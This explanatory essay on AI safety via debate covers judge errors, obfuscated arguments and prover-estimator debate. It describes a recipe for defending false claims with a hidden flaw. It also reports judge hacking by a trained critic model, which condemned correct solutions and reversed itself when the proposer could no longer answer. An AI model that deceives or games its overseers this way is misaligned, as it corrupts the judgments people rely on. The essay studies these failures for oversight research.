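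The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. These are the averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B:

| Instructions | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the arguments | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The same, with three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Reason step by step, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
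| Reason step by step, with three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The best single result was 0.54, from GPT-4o on DebatePedia. Better instructions also helped the models identify which arguments attacked or supported which others. With worked examples, their score for this task on DebatePedia rose from 0.31 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

Several things made the rankings worse:

- **Longer debates.** With the best instructions, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, and 0.28 and 0.33 for the two longer acts.
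- **A different order.** When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the relations between them, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The models seem to rely partly on the order of the conversation to guess who is answering whom.
- **Length and position of arguments.** With the simplest instructions, the correlation was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments but only 0.11 among the second-longest quarter. It also varied with an argument's position in the debate. Worked examples with reasoning removed most of the effect of length, but less of the effect of position.

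Larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, matched the best of the others on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, partly because its output often didn't follow the required format. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of what they can do.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model ranked the arguments badly. QuAD with equal base strengths ignores the content of the arguments, so a model can lose points for correctly ranking a false claim low.

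The ranking of arguments also depends on the formula. In a DebatePedia debate about whether random sobriety tests deter drunk driving, the claim that they do has one attacker and three supporters. The attacker has a supporter of its own, and two of the claim's supporters have attackers. QuAD gives the claim 0.49 and DF-QuAD gives it 0.48, and both rank it sixth of eight arguments. Quadratic energy gives it 0.66 and ranks it first. Even though the graph is a tree and every base strength is 0.5, the choice of formula determines whether the claim is accepted at a threshold of 0.5.

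## What an agreed verdict shows about truth

When an attack graph is finite and acyclic, Dung's four semantics give the root claim the same label, so the judge doesn't have to choose among them. But their agreement isn't four separate pieces of evidence for the claim, because all four start from the same attacks. It is good evidence that the label follows from those attacks, but no evidence that the attacks themselves are right. In the bridge debate, for example, leaving out E, the point about the weight of the test load, changed R from in to out under all four semantics.

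### From "in" to "true"

An argument is good, as the term is used here, if it does what its speaker uses it to do. The root claim is good if it is true. An objection is good if, all things considered, it gives a reason to reject its target. Claim A in the bridge debate may be true, but it is not a good objection, because a contractor has since replaced the cracked beam.

The argument from the label to the truth then runs as follows:

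1. The graph is well-founded, and the root claim is labelled in.
2. A good argument never has a good attacker.
3. A bad argument always has a good attacker somewhere in the graph.
4. Therefore the root claim is good, which means that it is true.

This argument is valid because of Dung's theorem. The two middle premises together mean that an argument is good exactly when all its attackers are bad. This is Caminada's rule with "good" for "in" and "bad" for "out", so labelling the good arguments in and the bad ones out passes his test. A well-founded graph has only one labelling that passes, so the labels the judge computes must be accurate. In the Nixon diamond, three labellings pass, and the graph doesn't determine which is accurate.

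The theorem doesn't support the two middle premises. A true claim can have a good attacker if the best available evidence is misleading. The premise about bad arguments is even more demanding, since it requires that a refutation exists, that a debater finds and states it, and that the judge accepts it. Even an irrelevant remark needs an answer. If the opponent says the bridge is ugly and the judge records this as an attack on R, R is out until somebody points out that looks have nothing to do with safety.

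In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) start from a different question and reach a similar list. They ask what debate would need in order to reward AI systems for the right behaviour. Their answer is good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees (roughly, assurance that training doesn't leave good moves untried).

### Judges who reject sound rebuttals

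Suppose the root claim is true and faces ten attacks, each met by one sound rebuttal. The judge wrongly rejects each rebuttal 5% of the time, independently of the others. The root claim stands only if the judge accepts all ten rebuttals, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The judge therefore rejects the true claim about 40% of the time.

A second rebuttal to each attack helps a great deal if the judge's errors about the two are independent. An attack then succeeds only if the judge rejects both, which has a probability of 0.0025, and the root stands with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or about 0.98. If the errors go together, most or all of this gain disappears:

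| Rebuttals to each attack | How the judge's errors are related | Chance that the root stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent | 0.60 |
| 2 | independent | 0.98 |
| 2 | having rejected one rebuttal, the judge rejects the other half the time | 0.78 |
| 2 | the judge rejects both or neither | 0.60 |

These figures are for a judge who considers the whole graph. In a single line of debate, the opponent raises only one attack. If each attack has one rebuttal, an opponent who picks at random wins 5% of the time. But an opponent who can predict the judge's mistakes will look for an attack whose rebuttal the judge will reject, and such an attack exists 40% of the time. Training debaters to win rewards them for learning to predict these mistakes.

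The judge's mistakes can also protect false claims. Suppose the root claim is false and the opponent states an attack that proves this. If the proponent may try ten bad rebuttals, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the judge will accept at least one about 40% of the time. The semantics agree in all these cases, including those where the verdict is wrong.

On unfamiliar subjects, real judges do much worse than 95%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments in which people chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single AI adviser, who argued for one of the answers, did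 not improve it. Debate helped, but a verdict that is right 58% of the time is poor evidence that the chosen statement is true.

Human judges' errors seem to be partly independent, because weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. For AI judges, no way of combining opinions significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. This is what we'd expect if the models tend to make the same mistakes, though the experiments didn't establish the cause. According to the same paper, Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

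Some errors come from how people reason rather than what they know. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether debaters gain an advantage by deliberately using rhetorical strategies, and notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier oversight experiment that had encouraging results. They suggest that its judges did well partly by answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. Such judges can look accurate without checking anything, and this stops working as oversight once the model knows much more than they do.

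### Whether every bad argument has a refutation

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argues for debate from almost exactly the premise that bad arguments have good attackers. Demski wanted an argument that didn't depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can settle a hard question by dividing it into parts small enough to check. Demski calls an explanation of what is wrong with an argument a defeater, and assumes that every bad argument has one. A bad defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too. In discussion with readers, Demski added that good arguments never have honest defeaters. With that addition, the assumption is the same as Caminada's rule.

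The case for the assumption is that it's hard to see what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain the fault. Demski doesn't claim that the assumption is clearly true.

A good argument may still have a fake defeater, which convinces the judge until somebody answers it. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, a losing debater has nothing to lose by trying one, because the debate may end before the answer comes. Demski therefore proposed a different scoring rule, in which the judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for what looks like a decisive defeater, the other debater loses 2, and conceding leaves the score unchanged. A debater who lies and is refuted therefore ends up 1 point worse off than if they had conceded.

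Rohin Shah, who is also one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that the ordinary zero-sum rules already make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that an honest debater can't do better by switching to dishonesty alone. Whether it is the only equilibrium depends on how long chains of defeaters can get:

- If every chain ends before the debate does, the honest side gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium.
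- If every argument, honest or not, has a defeater, the debate can go on forever and dishonesty is an equilibrium as well.
- If most chains end but some don't, honesty usually pays, though a dishonest strategy sometimes does equally well.

This is the same condition that Dung's theorem needs. If every argument has a defeater that convinces the judge, the graph contains an endless chain of attackers and may have two rival stable extensions. One of these may consist of the honest arguments, but nothing in the graph shows which one. Shah concluded that no scoring rule can then make honesty the only equilibrium, because the debaters have no way to tell honesty from dishonesty.

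Shah also found a flaw in the new scoring rule. Suppose the first debater lies. The second gains 1 point by refuting the lie, but then loses 2 if the first responds with a fake defeater. If that happens with probability *p*, refuting the lie earns 1 − 2*p* points on average. When *p* is above ½, the second debater does better to concede, and the lie goes unrefuted. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and later added a note to the essay admitting that it gives little reason to prefer the new rule.

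Demski suspects that a sufficiently clever adversary could find a convincing reply to any claim, but that convincing replies to false claims are easier to find. If so, the outcome of a debate depends on training and on how clever the debaters are, and it could get worse as they improve.

The exchange also produced an example of a true claim that loses. Suppose Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. A debater who says "fish" is right, but the opponent can object that there is no reason to believe it, and the debater has no answer. The claim is out, although it is true. Shah replied that the correct answer in such a case is that nobody can tell. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict about what the available arguments support, which is the most a debate can establish, rather than about what Plato ate.

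### Refutations that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that a refutation can exist even when neither debater can produce it. They tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. To find judges who could reason well but didn't already know the answers, they accepted only people who got five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

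The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. To keep debaters from dodging questions, the new rules required them to state explicit claims that the opponent could challenge one at a time. Debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let the opponent question a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word was used.

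Despite every change, a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano give no win rates, so we don't know how often such arguments won, but they could construct them for all the physics questions they were studying.

Suppose, for example, that the question is whether a very large number has factors other than 1 and itself. A quick test shows that it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater says that there are none below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but may not be able to say which. Anyone who could always say which, wherever the dividing line was drawn, could factor the number, and no known method does that efficiently.

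Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe, in terms of logic, for defending a false claim F. The debater picks another claim A that is about as likely to be true as not, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't.

The debater can then defend A in the same way with a new claim B, by asserting "if B, then A" and "if the first statement is true, then A". Both statements are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. The debater can split the second half of the original argument in the same way. Each round doubles the number of statements, so after 20 rounds there are 1,048,576, still with only one false.

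On the complete attack graph, the objection to that one statement is in and F is out. But an opponent who has to guess picks that statement about once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge checks a true statement and F survives. The opponent can't tell which reply is better, so choosing the wrong one isn't a blunder.

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so distrusting all such arguments is not a reliable remedy. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew out, less than half of the tree already had around 30 statements. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final statements to side with the honest debater, which they call "probably unreasonable". An expert who has seen many similar problems might sense that an argument is suspicious, but that intuition is hard to turn into something a lay judge can check.

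How much, then, should a judge infer from the fact that nobody refuted a claim? Suppose that the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, that the opponent never refutes a true claim, and that the opponent refutes a false one with probability *h*. The probability that an unrefuted claim is true is then 1/(2 − *h*):

| Chance that the opponent refutes a false claim | Chance that an unrefuted claim is true |
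|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| one in a million | barely above 50% |

Every row has the label "in". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) discusses judges in this position, who cannot treat a failure to refute as proof. In its experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and skilled human debaters helped the judge more than a single adviser did.

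### Probabilities instead of labels

The main theoretical reply to obfuscated arguments no longer asks the opponent to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the prover, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The current version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from July 2026, has these rules:

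1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that tends to be larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
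4. An automatic check compares these probabilities with Bob's earlier one. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice named, she gains on average, and if they are inconsistent in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with that as the new claim.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides the remaining claim directly, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from that decision.

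Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds have higher stakes, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate more than makes up for her earlier losses.

For example, suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten steps, all of which must hold. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Under the usual rules, Bob would have to attack one step, and he would choose a sound one nine times out of ten. Here he can instead say that each step has a 90% chance of being right and that exactly one is wrong. Those probabilities are consistent with the conclusion having no chance of being right.

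Alice now has to find a step where 90% is the wrong number. If she picks one at random and says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the step is right and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The labels "in" and "out" can't express Bob's position. If he labelled all ten steps "in", he would have to accept the conclusion, and if he labelled any particular step "out", he would probably be mistaken.

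Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by spreading small doubts over many steps, so the protocol guarantees an honest Alice's success only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

If a proof needs all nine of its steps to hold, the errors could fall on different steps at different times, so the conclusion can fail with probability 9ε, and ρ is 9. If the claim is instead that most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do, at least two of those six must be wrong to overturn the majority. That can happen with probability at most 3ε, so ρ is 3. The amount of training that Alice and Bob need grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, they need about 729 debates for the proof and 27 for the drug claim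 before the outcomes carry a useful signal.

The protocol needs stability only so that honest arguments can win. Even without stability, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gain close to what her rate of correct answers earns her. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting claims, including true ones that have no stable argument. This is the right way to err for someone who wants to know whether an accepted claim is true.

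The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it is a reason to expect training to favour correct answers, but not to believe the verdict of any one debate. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires knowing the truth at every step, so nobody can run it. The computation Bob needs also grows very fast with the number of sub-claims, by a factor of about ten billion for ten of them. The original proof had an error. Three researchers, who have since joined as co-authors, found it and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

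Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function, who can say it is probably full of bugs but can't point to one. Barnes, commenting on their post, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had originally asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in her earlier post.

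Irving agreed with her. Barnes also pointed out that the stability condition then in use excluded proofs in which every step is necessary. The revised definition admits such proofs, but with ρ equal to the number of steps, so the protocol does no better on them than checking steps at random. Her reservation therefore still seems right. Prover-estimator debate makes an accepted claim more trustworthy, mostly by accepting fewer claims, and nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments.

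In the same discussion, a reader asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as rating anything that sounds positive as probable. Irving replied that this could make the method unsafe before the debate rules come into play. He added that Alice and Bob need similar abilities, since a stronger Alice could exploit weaknesses that Bob can't see. Yet Robin Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that debate's advantage over training with a single model comes from differences in what the debaters know, and disappears if they learned from identical data. Debaters who are similar enough to catch each other's tricks may therefore have little to teach the judge.

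### What happens when models train on debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, tiny by current standards. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Bob learned to match his probabilities to the judge's decisions, and every fifth round Alice learned to increase her reward.

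Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far her behaviour had moved from the original model's barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob answered with probabilities near 50%.

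Guan and Hou say the agents converged to degenerate strategies that either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative play. Bob's habit of answering "about 50%" fits the second description. The evidence for exploitation is much weaker, because Alice's behaviour hardly changed, so she can't have learned to exploit anybody. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but the limitations they list, including small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards, could also explain it. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. The study shows that the protocol is hard to train at small scale, but leaves open whether it works.

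Larger models trained on simpler forms of debate do learn. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first increase in a judge's accuracy from training the debaters. In more recent experiments by Kenton and colleagues, peak accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.6% when the model trained without an opponent, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a fallible judge's opinion and training on correct answers.

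That result depended on a word limit for the critic. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which one model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, a second criticised them and had the last word, and a weaker model judged. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the game, it would first agree that a solution appeared correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

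A stronger judge took longer to drift but drifted the same way. Each setting had only one training run, so the details may not replicate, but the incentive is clear enough, because the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge and not penalized for false objections.

More turns sometimes help. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found that longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. It imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge liked best. However, Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved verdicts only if the critic was already better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opponent who can't recognise a false claim won't refute it, even with more turns. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that even slight noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately harm what the debaters learn.

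In the experiments by Wells and colleagues, the proposer kept getting more accurate while the judge was getting worse. The likely reason is that the judge was still somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one, even when it would probably reject both. Debate can therefore be useful for training even if many of its verdicts are wrong, because training only requires a reward that favours correct answers on average. Someone who relies on a single verdict, however, needs that verdict to be right. Barnes has asked for experiments that apply this higher standard by testing whether debate gets the correct answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline.
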